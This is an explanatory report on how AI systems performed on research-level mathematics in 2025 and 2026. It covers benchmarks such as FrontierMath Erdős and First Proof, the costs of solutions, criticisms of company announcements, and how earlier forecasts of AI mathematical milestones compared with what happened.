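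Other authors were more impressed. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, who studies low-dimensional topology, Hass suggested a harder version, and the model solved that too. The number theorist Ken Ono reviewed a solution to another problem favourably overall but found its written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. One author, whose problem was unsolved, suspected that models kept failing because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When this author had attempted the proof in their own research, they had found that the truth was subtler.

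Contests that require proofs test directly whether a model can justify its answer. MathArena, a project in which people grade public models' proofs of new contest problems, ran the 2025 Olympiad test. But people have to read every proof, and an exam with six problems is too small to track progress from month to month.

### The general trend

The ECI combines many benchmarks, so errors in any one of them affect it less. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also notes a smaller acceleration, of 40% in October 2024, in a separate measure by the research group METR.

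Epoch AI gives a score of 109 points to Google's GLaM, the best model in December 2021, 127 to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) and 154 to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). These scores imply a rise of roughly 8 points a year before April 2024 and nearly 17 a year afterwards. The earlier rate is much less certain, because GLaM's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 116.

| Model | Public release | ECI score | Score expected at about 17 points a year | Score expected at 8 points a year |
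|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | Starting point | Starting point |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161 | 163 | 158 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 167 | 160 |

Fable 5's score comes from Mikhail Doroshenko, who compiles a digest of benchmark results, and Astra's comes from Epoch AI. The scores come from different editions of the index, so a gap of one or two points means little. The faster rate fits both 2026 models well, and there is no sign of further acceleration by September.

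### Whether the announcements were ahead of the curves

When OpenAI announced the unit distance result in May 2026, in which a model settled a famous open problem, the result looked far ahead of the benchmarks. The best systems were still failing about half of Tier 4, a test with known answers. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored only 40%, and Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician had scored 48% without the usual limits on computation.

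The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to June 13, 2026* (2026) paraphrases an Epoch AI researcher who thought the audit's corrected scores explained why models had looked weak while they were solving open problems. GPT-5.5 Pro already scored 78% on the corrected Tier 4. Forecasters who had trusted the original scores were surprised in May partly because they had underestimated the public models.

Astra's ten results in August were also roughly on schedule, at least by the general index and assuming the internal version was about as good as the released one. Extending the faster rate from November 2025 gives 165 or 166 points on the day of the announcement, and the released version later scored 166. The index averages many subjects, so it could hide a larger advance in mathematics, where Astra scored 170. On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-5.5 Pro failed nine problems, Fable 5 failed five and Astra failed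 one. This progress is fast but fairly steady, although Astra was so close to the maximum score that the test could not have shown a much bigger jump.

The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof and the October release is harder to compare with the trend. OpenAI did not publish enough benchmark scores to give it an ECI rating, and Tier 4 would not help because Astra had already solved all but one of its problems. The model could be a month or a year ahead of the trend, and a forecaster would need harder problems to tell which.

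## Open problems attempted under fixed conditions

Open problems are hard enough to distinguish between models that answer nearly every FrontierMath question correctly. But OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the problems and budgets for their 2026 announcements, so outsiders can't easily compare the results with each other or with those of public models. Other groups have drawn up fixed lists of research problems, tested several AI systems on them under the same conditions, and counted both failures and successes.

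### Tao's criticism of the evidence

Terence Tao criticised the public evidence about AI's mathematical ability in a lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. The written version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), contains four complaints. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used. They don't make clear how much people helped. And readers often can't tell how much of a solution was already in the literature.

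Tao also points out that the general claim is vague. In his wording, "some" AI tools will, at "some" expense and with "some" human supervision, accomplish "some" research tasks with "some" success rate. People can accept the same results and still disagree about AI because they interpret each "some" differently.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) add a fifth complaint in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which is that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems. Outsiders therefore can't tell when models first became able to prove a result, or whether a rival's model could do it too. The proof that non-sofic groups exist is an example, since users soon got it from two public models.

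OpenAI's August results had most of these weaknesses. According to Harvey in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many. Harvey wanted the next test to be "a pre-committed open-problem set where every failure counts". Epoch AI published such a set on 1 September.

### How FrontierMath Erdős works

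Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website listing 1,217 problems posed by Paul Erdős, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Some have been central to their fields for decades. Others were obscure until the website publicised them, and AI solved many of these by slightly changing well-known techniques. Bloom had therefore criticised people who treated the whole website as a benchmark for AI.

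For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed especially interesting and difficult. Each had to be important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports Bloom's rough estimate that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

The conjectures have no answer key, so a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean. Epoch AI checks the result with comparator, the tool that the Lean manual recommends for untrusted proofs. The model works without human guidance or internet access, but it has mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, and the attempt ends when the model succeeds, spends $300 or has worked for 72 hours.

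These rules address every complaint except overlap with earlier literature, and choosing open problems only partly addresses that one. A model can't copy a complete solution that doesn't exist, but it can still combine published ideas in a way that turns out to take little originality. Experts may need a long time to judge whether it has done so.

### The first scores

Epoch AI first ran five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, solved none.

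Later attempts make it unlikely that Astra's two successes against zero were luck, which that result alone could not rule out. Astra solved the same two conjectures in all eight further attempts, each time for less than $300. The other four models each had one attempt at each conjecture, and all eight attempts failed. Epoch AI varied the set-up between Astra's attempts, but the contrast is still strong evidence that Astra was the better model.

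The scores of zero are much less informative. Fable 5.1 is stronger than GPT-5.5 on other tests, but no problem on this list was easy enough to show the difference. A model could improve a great deal before its score rose above zero. Even Astra's score is only a rough guide to other problems of this kind, because 2 successes in 68 are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.4% to 10%.

The whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. This matches the estimate for OpenAI's August results that was based on the rumour of about 500 attempted problems. The match makes the rumour more believable, although the problems were different and the August estimate also involved a guess about the cost of failures.

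A pricing error by Epoch AI also showed how Astra performed with a larger budget. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to reach the $300 limit had actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and excluded one solution because it had cost $405. With a limit of about $550, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68 instead of 2. The correction isn't perfect, because Astra's budget display showed only about $160 spent when the true figure was $300, and the model might have worked differently with an accurate display.

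### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra extra attempts, with larger budgets and various setups. These don't count towards its score. Across all attempts, it solved five conjectures at least once.

| Problem | Conjecture | Result | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | A network can be as close as you like to needing two colours and still need infinitely many | Disproved | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
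| 126 | The number of primes that divide sums of pairs from n whole numbers grows faster than log n | Proved | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different totals, the largest number is at least a fixed fraction of 2^n | Disproved | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | A network with enough links contains every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
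| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, avoiding some two-colourable pattern limits a network of n points to about n^α links | Proved | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different total, and asks how small the largest number can be. The first n powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, and the largest of them is half of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets whose largest number was only about 22% of 2^n. Astra showed that this fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough, whereas Erdős had thought it couldn't fall below some fixed positive value.

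Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962. Bloom calls Astra's proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Bloom considers the proof of Problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and mathematicians will need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so the larger budget probably mattered for these three. Repeated attempts also mattered for problems 548 and 571, which Astra solved in only one of three tries.

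Neither helped with most of the conjectures on the list. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, including the benchmark run, and solved none. If its average chance of success had been 2% per attempt, the chance of every attempt failing would have been about 3%.

All these attempts cost over $220,000. Epoch AI spent about $200,000 beyond the benchmark run to get three more solutions, or around $67,000 each. Some of that money went on testing set-ups and repeating the easy conjectures, so a better-planned search might have cost less. But a forecaster shouldn't assume that ten times the budget gives ten times the solutions.

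### Why 17 conjectures had solutions by late October

Mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) by 29 October, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Eight weeks earlier, Astra had solved 3%. Many of the 17 solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

The two percentages measure different things. Astra's score covers one attempt by one model at each conjecture, while the count of 17 includes solutions by anyone at any cost. Those 17 include the five that Astra solved in Epoch AI's own tests, so the stronger results since then account for at most 12.

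Some of the 17 may also only partly solve a problem. For example, mathematicians want to know the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. They knew the answer was 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from the October release, lists a proof that five colours aren't enough. This settles one of the 68 conjectures, but the conjectures for 6 and 7 remain open.

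A larger budget per attempt probably isn't the main reason for the remaining gap. Epoch AI's $300 limit is within the range Leech and colleagues estimated for the average cost of an October result. The Erdős solutions may have cost more than average, but Astra didn't get close to 17 even when Epoch AI raised the limit.

OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 is the number of problems, not attempts, and OpenAI may have tried each problem many times. At a success rate below 2%, Astra would need at least 600 more attempts to find 12 more solutions, and probably far more, because the successes would tend to fall on the same few conjectures. Those attempts would still have cost OpenAI much less than the Navier–Stokes effort, so cost alone doesn't rule them out. Dent reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent, but OpenAI could still have run the same prompt several times and kept the best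 answer.

The need to write proofs in Lean could explain much of the difference. A mathematician can cite a known theorem in one line, but a Lean proof must derive it if the standard library doesn't contain it. OpenAI's proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages long in ordinary language, and the first Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Going by Willison's estimate for Navier–Stokes, the public price of Astra's output is $50 per million tokens, so $300 buys at most 6 million. At ten tokens a line, that Lean proof would need 12 million. A much shorter version might be possible, but a model could still work out the mathematics and exhaust its budget before finishing the Lean proof.

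Astra's successes fit this explanation. Its proofs for problems 74 and 126 use elementary methods, and its proof for problem 548 is short, so they needed little that was missing from the library. Another possible explanation is that models are better at elementary arguments. To distinguish the two, somebody would have to read the failed attempts for correct ideas that never became complete Lean proofs. It would also help to know the length of OpenAI's Lean proofs for the same conjectures, to see which could have fit within a $300 budget.

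Human help is harder to assess. Epoch AI's runs had none, but OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the October proofs. OpenAI didn't choose these 68 problems, so it couldn't have inflated its success rate by leaving out hard ones. However, the list had been public for five weeks, and the company may have given it extra attention.

The remaining factor, a stronger model, is probably the most important. OpenAI described the model behind the October release as significantly more capable than Astra, which had itself succeeded reliably on two conjectures where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. But nobody outside OpenAI has run the October model under Epoch AI's conditions, so we can't yet separate its ability from the effects of repeated attempts and of Lean.

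Epoch AI concluded on 1 September that major AI breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon". That was a fair description of Astra at $300 per problem. A forecaster who applied it to the best AI in existence would have been badly out of date by 6 October. OpenAI had already started training the stronger model when the benchmark came out.

### Research problems with unpublished solutions

The second round of First Proof responded differently to the same complaints. Its ten problems, like those of the first round, came from mathematicians' own unpublished work, so each had a solution, which nobody can guarantee for an Erdős conjecture. The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, using models that were public on 28 May 2026.

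The systems wrote proofs in ordinary language, so they did not have to formalize them in Lean. Thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three experts assigned to each, without knowing who had written them. They judged the writing, originality and citations as well as the mathematics. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, a generous count because a problem passes if any one of four systems solves it. First Proof (2026) reports results for individual systems in its announcement of the third round. In the second round, OpenAI's model solved five problems on its own for $117 in total, while ProofCouncil, a scaffold built around an OpenAI model, solved seven for $3,200.

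In the third round, in October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, now using Astra, solved nine for $1,888. In both rounds the scaffold solved two more problems than the model alone, at 27 times the cost in the earlier round and 52 times in October. Extra computation and a good scaffold help, but the improvement between rounds cost much less. Some of that improvement could have come from easier problems, since each round uses only ten new ones.

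Astra scored seven out of ten in the third round, spending less than $4 per problem, while the score on FrontierMath Erdős was 3%. The difference is probably due to the choice of problems. The third-round problems all had solutions of at most 12 pages, which their contributors had already found, whereas Bloom's conjectures had defeated many mathematicians, and some may have no short solution. Both tests support the claim that AI can solve research problems, despite their very different success rates.

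Fixed conditions also allow a fair comparison between companies. The third round included a system based on Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model. All of the system's submissions contained major errors, and reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. On this test, open models were therefore at least ten months behind the best closed ones, much more than the four months Epoch AI found on general benchmarks.

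### Problems with answers that a program can check

Epoch AI's older collection of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains only problems whose solution is an object or an algorithm that an ordinary program can test, so checking solutions requires neither Lean nor human referees. One problem is to find a polynomial whose roots have a particular, very rare kind of symmetry. A computer can quickly check a candidate, but no known search method could find a solution.

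The collection began with a pilot of 14 problems, on which Epoch AI tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think in an ordinary chat window. The models could generally solve easier versions with known answers, but on the real problems they sometimes identified the question as open and stopped working on it. Such a failure is weak evidence about whether a model could have found the answer with a different prompt.

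Kevin Barreto and Liam Price soon got a solution to one of the open problems from GPT-5.4 Pro, a slightly newer public model. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could then all solve the problem at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own scaffold. If a laboratory had announced the solution as the work of an unreleased model, outsiders might have thought the laboratory was well ahead of its competitors.

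Epoch AI expanded the collection to 50 problems in July, and AI had solved three by the end of the month, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI gives each model four runs at each problem, with a million output tokens per run. It doesn't publish percentage scores, because it retires a problem once somebody solves it. Forecasters can use the collection to see what kinds of problem AI has solved, but not to compare two models directly.

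Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that 10% to 40% of the 50 problems have no solution that its programs could accept, because the object sought either doesn't exist or is too large to check. On that estimate, even a perfect mathematician would solve only 30 to 45 of them. In July, Epoch AI also removed two problems because their checking programs didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

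By July, OpenAI was the only company that had bought access to the checking programs. Buyers must tell Epoch AI when a solution passes, but OpenAI could fail at a problem many times without anyone outside the company knowing. The original complaint about announcements therefore still applies to any solution a company finds in private.

### A search through 353 Erdős statements

Adamczewski and Bloom describe the largest of these efforts, in which Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI agent on a public collection of 353 Erdős statements. The collection held every statement that volunteers and researchers had already translated into Lean, whether or not it was interesting. The agent resolved nine, or 2.5%.

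This rate is close to Astra's 3%, but the 353 statements included easier variants and separate parts of the same problem, whereas Bloom had picked his 68 for their difficulty. The nine successes covered seven Erdős problems, of which the agent unambiguously solved four. Two others are still open, because the agent resolved only some parts of one and a variant of the other. The answer to the seventh depended on which meaning of "density" Erdős had intended.

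A forecaster who knows only that a system solved nine of 353 statements can't say how good it is. Those numbers give a success rate, but someone also has to judge how hard and how important the problems were.

### Limits of fixed problem sets

Bloom describes his selection as personal and subjective. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums. A single new idea might conceivably solve all seven and raise the score by about ten percentage points. The list also reflects the interests of Erdős and Bloom, so results on it reveal little about fields such as algebraic geometry. And it tests only whether a model can answer a good question, although many mathematicians find it harder to think of the right question.

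A fixed budget of $300 buys more computation as prices fall, so a higher score in 2027 might partly reflect cheaper models. The score would still be useful for forecasting what customers will be able to afford, but a forecaster who wants to measure ability should also look at how much computation each model used.

Published solutions are a more serious problem. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by late October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, so the new proofs could not have been in their training data. Models trained after October may well have the proofs in theirs, so Epoch AI plans to remove solved conjectures and compare all models on the rest.

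This makes the comparison between models fair but changes what a score means. Removing the 17 solved conjectures leaves 51, and Astra's score on those is zero because everything it solved is among the 17. A later model that solved two of the 51 would score 4%, barely above Astra's original 3%, even though both conjectures had remained open after Astra and OpenAI's October release. Forecasters tracking progress on this list should therefore record which conjectures are solved and when, and compare percentages only between models that attempted the same ones.

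## How past forecasts of AI mathematics turned out

By 2021, forecasters were publishing predictions about when AI would reach specific milestones in mathematics. The best systems could then solve about 7% of a standard set of contest problems. Many of those predictions can now be checked, and most were too cautious, some by more than twenty years. Forecasts for the end of 2025 were much closer, although the one about mathematics was less accurate than it looks.

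### The MATH benchmark

MATH is a benchmark of contest problems without multiple-choice options. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, whose research group built it, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. He asked the forecasters to predict the best score by any AI system as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The record at the time was 6.9%.

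| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | At least 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reports that the forecasters had considered a score as high as the first result extremely unlikely. Steinhardt and Alexander Wei, then one of Steinhardt's doctoral students, had expected even slower progress. Wei thought everyone else was too optimistic and predicted 30% for July 2025, the month in which he announced OpenAI's Olympiad gold.

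Careless forecasting probably doesn't explain the miss. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give on some questions, but Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the record score would be above 50.3% in 2026, a level it passed in 2022.

The size of the miss depended on the date of one paper. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the record for June 2022 would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic.

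Forecasts improved greatly after Minerva. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a forecast for the following June, and the result fell at its 41st percentile. Reviewing the forecast in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) found that it had allowed for larger models but had mistakenly left out the extra data that developers would train them on. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as Steinhardt.

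A later Metaculus forecast is weak evidence of foresight, although it was even closer to the result. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked for the best score by 2025. The final community forecast was 95% and the result was 94.8%, but the question stayed open until the day it resolved, so by the end forecasters mostly just needed to know the latest score.

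### Olympiad gold by 2025

In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, disagreed about how soon AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They agreed to forecast whether an AI built before the contest could do so in any year from 2022 to 2025, within the students' time limits. Christiano's final probability was 8% and Yudkowsky's was 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

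The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked participants in a 2022 tournament how likely the same event was. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong forecasting record. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the specialists gave gold by 2025 a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%.

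People also bet on the event at Manifold, a site where users trade in play money and the price of a contract serves as a probability. Shortly before the result, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%, and *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which covered only the 2025 contest, stood at 38%.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard in July 2025, which gives these Brier scores:

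| Forecaster | When | Probability of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| Specialists | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold, 2025 contest only | Shortly before the contest | 38% | 0.38 |
| Manifold, any contest by the end of 2025 | Shortly before the result | 45% | 0.30 |

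Answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any of them. One event can't show that 8% was unreasonable, but the tournament's participants also underestimated AI on three other benchmarks. Across all four questions, the specialists gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. They overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

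Christiano attributes part of the error to a classic mistake, overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. At first, 2025 seemed totally out of reach, and Christiano raised the estimate to 8% only after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Progress was also fast, and before the 2025 contest Christiano wrote that public progress over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of expectations.

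Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads. Both 2025 models failed on problem 6, the hardest that year. Christiano was too pessimistic about medals but may have been about right, at least until 2025, that the hardest problems were much further off.

Two other markets on the same contest went the opposite way because of their rules. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) was about whether outsiders could get gold from a model available before the contest. It resolved as "No", which was debatable given the reported gold-level result from Gemini 2.5 Pro in a scaffold. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, a real-money market with about $1 million in trades, relied on two outside organisations, each running its own AI challenge, to confirm a win. In its last trades, a "Yes" share cost a tenth of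 a cent.

### The forecasts that came close

Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of the year, in a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after the o3 announcement | 40% | 40.7% |
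| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, or 71.7% after the o3 announcement | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one, and far too low only on Cybench. These results are the main evidence that forecasters do not always underestimate AI. On FrontierMath, 76.5% of the valid 80% ranges contained the result, so forecasters also judged their own uncertainty well. An older review, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 259 AI questions and found weak evidence that Metaculus users had expected more progress than occurred.

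Respondents to the 2025 survey, however, were unusually optimistic about AI. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Even so, they predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. Their success in forecasting benchmark results that year doesn't show that mathematicians or superforecasters would have done as well.

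The combined median FrontierMath forecast of 40% also benefited from two errors that cancelled out. The median of forecasts made before the o3 announcement was about 30 points too low, while the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high.

Errors in the benchmark's answer key matter even more. Epoch AI's later audit implies that a score of 40.7% on the original version corresponds to solving roughly 70% of the sound problems. Epoch AI's review reports that its writer expected in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50%, and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The review came before the audit and treats this as a mistake. In hindsight, 75% was close to what the models could do, and the recorded score was much lower because the test was faulty. With a correct answer key, the same survey median would have been about 30 points too low.

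### Publishable theorems and Millennium problems

The largest errors concern research mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey asking AI researchers when 39 tasks would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. The combined forecasts, based on about 250 estimates per task, gave a 50% chance that AI could prove theorems publishable in today's top mathematics journals within 22 years (the mid-2040s), and solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem within 27 years (around 2050).

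AI did both in 2026. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the AI's proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed less than four months later. The survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, so a strict reading would put the Millennium task's feasibility in late 2025. The definition also covers what laboratories can do internally, so the delay before a model's public release doesn't explain the researchers' error.

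More recent forecasts were closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked them for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The median forecast was 60% by 2040 and, according to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, 20% by 2030. The event happened about a year after the survey. The question's wording would have counted even a human proof with a lot of AI help. Only 23% of the panel expected models to saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and its hardest tier was saturated in September 2026.

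In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster said the Millennium question hadn't felt harder to answer than the others. He added that how hard it was would ultimately depend on how accurate the forecasts turned out to be.

Public forecasting sites were also too cautious, and their rules again affect the score:

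- Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% at some point before the 2026 results. AI has now solved one with more than three years to spare, though the market may wait for formal acceptance.
- The Metaculus user isinlor (2020), in *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI*, asked whether AI would solve the next problem to fall. The forecast in late 2025 was 38%, and the answer appears to be yes.
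- Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, with about a one in four chance before 2030. A proof checked in Lean is not enough to resolve it.

### Forecasts from early 2026

By January 2026, forecasters had seen the Olympiad results and several solutions to minor open problems. That month, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that AI would not solve any Millennium problem on its own in the next ten years. Litt expected at most one to be solved by anyone, and gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15% chance. AI progress had barely changed that estimate, because Litt thought the tasks AI could help with were not the main obstacles to solving major conjectures.

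Two of the problems were solved within eleven months. Litt had thought a solution to Navier–Stokes was possible, but he had in mind a team working with Google DeepMind, perhaps using more traditional neural networks than the reasoning models OpenAI used. OpenAI staff directed the search, so someone with a strict definition of "on its own" could still defend the prediction about autonomy. Alpöge guided the Riemann proof, so it doesn't count against that prediction, but it does count against the 15% estimate.

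Litt also wrote that models had not made an interesting new definition, posed a good conjecture, built a theory or developed a new technique, and that they couldn't do work that takes a person six months. It is harder to say whether this assessment was wrong. The unit distance proof used existing tools in a surprising place, which Litt might regard as a step towards a new technique. People don't yet understand the Riemann proof well enough to separate Claude's ideas from Alpöge's. Models may have gained the missing abilities during the year, or some famous problems may not have needed them.

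Litt's bet with Tamay Besiroglu, one of the creators of FrontierMath, was less pessimistic. Litt offered 3-to-1 odds that by early 2030 AI would not be able to produce papers at the level of the *Annals* autonomously, repeatedly and for about $100,000 each. Those odds imply a 25% chance that it would, and by January Litt thought 25% was a little low. Besiroglu now looks likely to win. The cost per result in OpenAI's October release was roughly $11,000 at most, even counting failed attempts. However, few of those results may be good enough for the *Annals*, and experts will need time to decide which are.

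A forecast made just after the unit distance result did better. In May, the same contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* bet that progress would not soon plateau, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people would struggle to dismiss as easier than expected. The August, September and November results support this. The bet had no probability or deadline, so it can't be scored, and its author had just examined the strongest evidence at the time.

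One forecast from the spring, Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems*, is still open. It gave a 51% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would solve a breakthrough-level problem, the highest of four levels in Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems. AI must solve the problem before any human does, and problems that Epoch AI adds later also count. Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count, because the collection doesn't include that kind of problem. The autumn's results are a good reason to raise the forecast well above 51%, but some of the collection's problems may have no solution that Epoch AI's programs could accept.

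### Whether announcements improved forecasts

Only a few forecasts have figures from both before and after an announcement, such as that of Minerva. The tournament's superforecasters first gave only a 5% chance, around July 2022, that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. They later raised their estimates to account for Minerva, which made them more accurate, since the record reached about 95%. Their final forecasts still gave the outcome a probability of only 9.3%. The specialists started higher, possibly because they had already heard about Minerva.

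The o3 announcement also cut the error in the median FrontierMath forecast from about 30 percentage points to about 10, though some of that drop could be because different people answered the survey before and after the announcement. The 25% score OpenAI reported was a poor guide to how the product it released in April would score, but a useful sign of what other models would score by December.

That case also showed an inconsistency in what people were forecasting. The survey gave OpenAI's internal score as a starting point, but Epoch AI's own tests determined the result. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* argued over whether to count a 32% score that OpenAI had measured itself. One saw no reason to think OpenAI had made up the score, while another said companies had every incentive to exaggerate.

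The price in Manifold's main Olympiad market rose by at least 20 points around Google DeepMind's silver-medal result in July 2024, and at one point reached about 85%. It gradually fell to 45% as the 2025 contest approached, then jumped to 93% when OpenAI announced gold. That jump made the price more accurate, but OpenAI was announcing the very event that traders were predicting. The 2024 rise is more interesting because traders correctly anticipated a result a year away. A forecaster who stayed at 85% would have had a Brier score of 0.02, against 0.30 for the price just before the result.

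Traders may have lowered the price because no company seemed close to gold. But Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a three-person team that did the work in two months, so the lack of visible progress in the spring was weak evidence that nobody would succeed in July.

Other moves are hard to interpret. Octagon AI describes a market on the next Millennium Prize that jumped to 40% in early February 2026 and then fell to 15%, but it doesn't give a cause. The jump came at about the time of First Proof's first questions, but nothing else connects the two. If traders were estimating the chance of a proof, the later fall was in the wrong direction, though the prize can be awarded long after a proof.

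These cases are too few to show how much announcements usually improve forecasts. They also come from years in which AI mostly beat expectations, so almost any news that raised a forecast would have made it more accurate. A fair test would include announcements that raised expectations too far, and would record the same people's forecasts shortly before and after each announcement.

### Why the forecasts missed

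Forecasters' ignorance of unreleased models can explain only a small part of their longer-range errors. If laboratories are three months ahead of what the public can see, an outsider who is right about everything else will be about three months late. The AI researchers' estimate for a Millennium problem was more than twenty years late. Secrecy also couldn't have misled Litt about the model that solved Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI didn't start training it until seven months after the interview.

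Unreleased models matter much more for forecasts with short deadlines. In July 2025, OpenAI's team had information that could have moved the Olympiad market far from 45%. One participant in the 2022 tournament withdrew from a question about MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

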